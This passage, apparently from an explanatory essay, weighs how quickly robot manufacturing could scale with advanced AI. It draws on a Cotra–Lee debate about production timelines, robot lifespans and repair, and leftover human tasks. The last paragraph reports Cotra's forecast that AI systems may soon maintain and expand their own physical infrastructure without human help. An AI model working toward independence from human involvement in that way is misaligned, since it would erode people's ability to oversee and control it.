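The technology journalist Timothy B. Lee expects the manufacturing stage to be slow as well. In a debate with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, he estimates that going from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable robots would take 10 to 20 years (Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*). His example is Starship's delivery robots, which worked well on a university campus six years before the debate but are still not common, perhaps because of maintenance costs.

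Repairs matter especially if robots are to build robots. A factory that makes 10 million robots a year will have 30 million at work if each lasts three years, but only 2.5 million if each lasts three months. If a group of robots wears out before it can build replacements, its numbers shrink. Wartime output figures don't help estimate these losses, because they measure how many weapons were built, not how long they lasted.

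Lee also doubts that the last few human tasks will disappear quickly. A mine in Chile may need a person on site for the 1% of jobs its robots cannot do, and much of the knowledge needed to run a chip factory exists only in the heads of its staff. Binder's answer to this kind of objection is that if people were still needed for one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it required more workers. That works only if the people freed from the other tasks have the right skills and can move to where they are needed. Specialized equipment could also hold back growth. The Dutch company ASML makes only about 65 of its most advanced chip-making machines a year, according to *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*.

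Cotra thinks that robots' limited intelligence is a bigger obstacle than their bodies, so better AI could make existing designs much more useful. She considers it more likely than not that within ten years AI systems will be able to maintain and expand their own physical infrastructure without human help. Lee puts the chance of this within 20 years at less than 10%. Cotra also thinks advanced AI might skip conventional robots by designing tiny or partly biological machines, which would make bomber and tank production a poor comparison. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a later Forethought podcast, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for industry doubling every week and the limits that natural resources might set.
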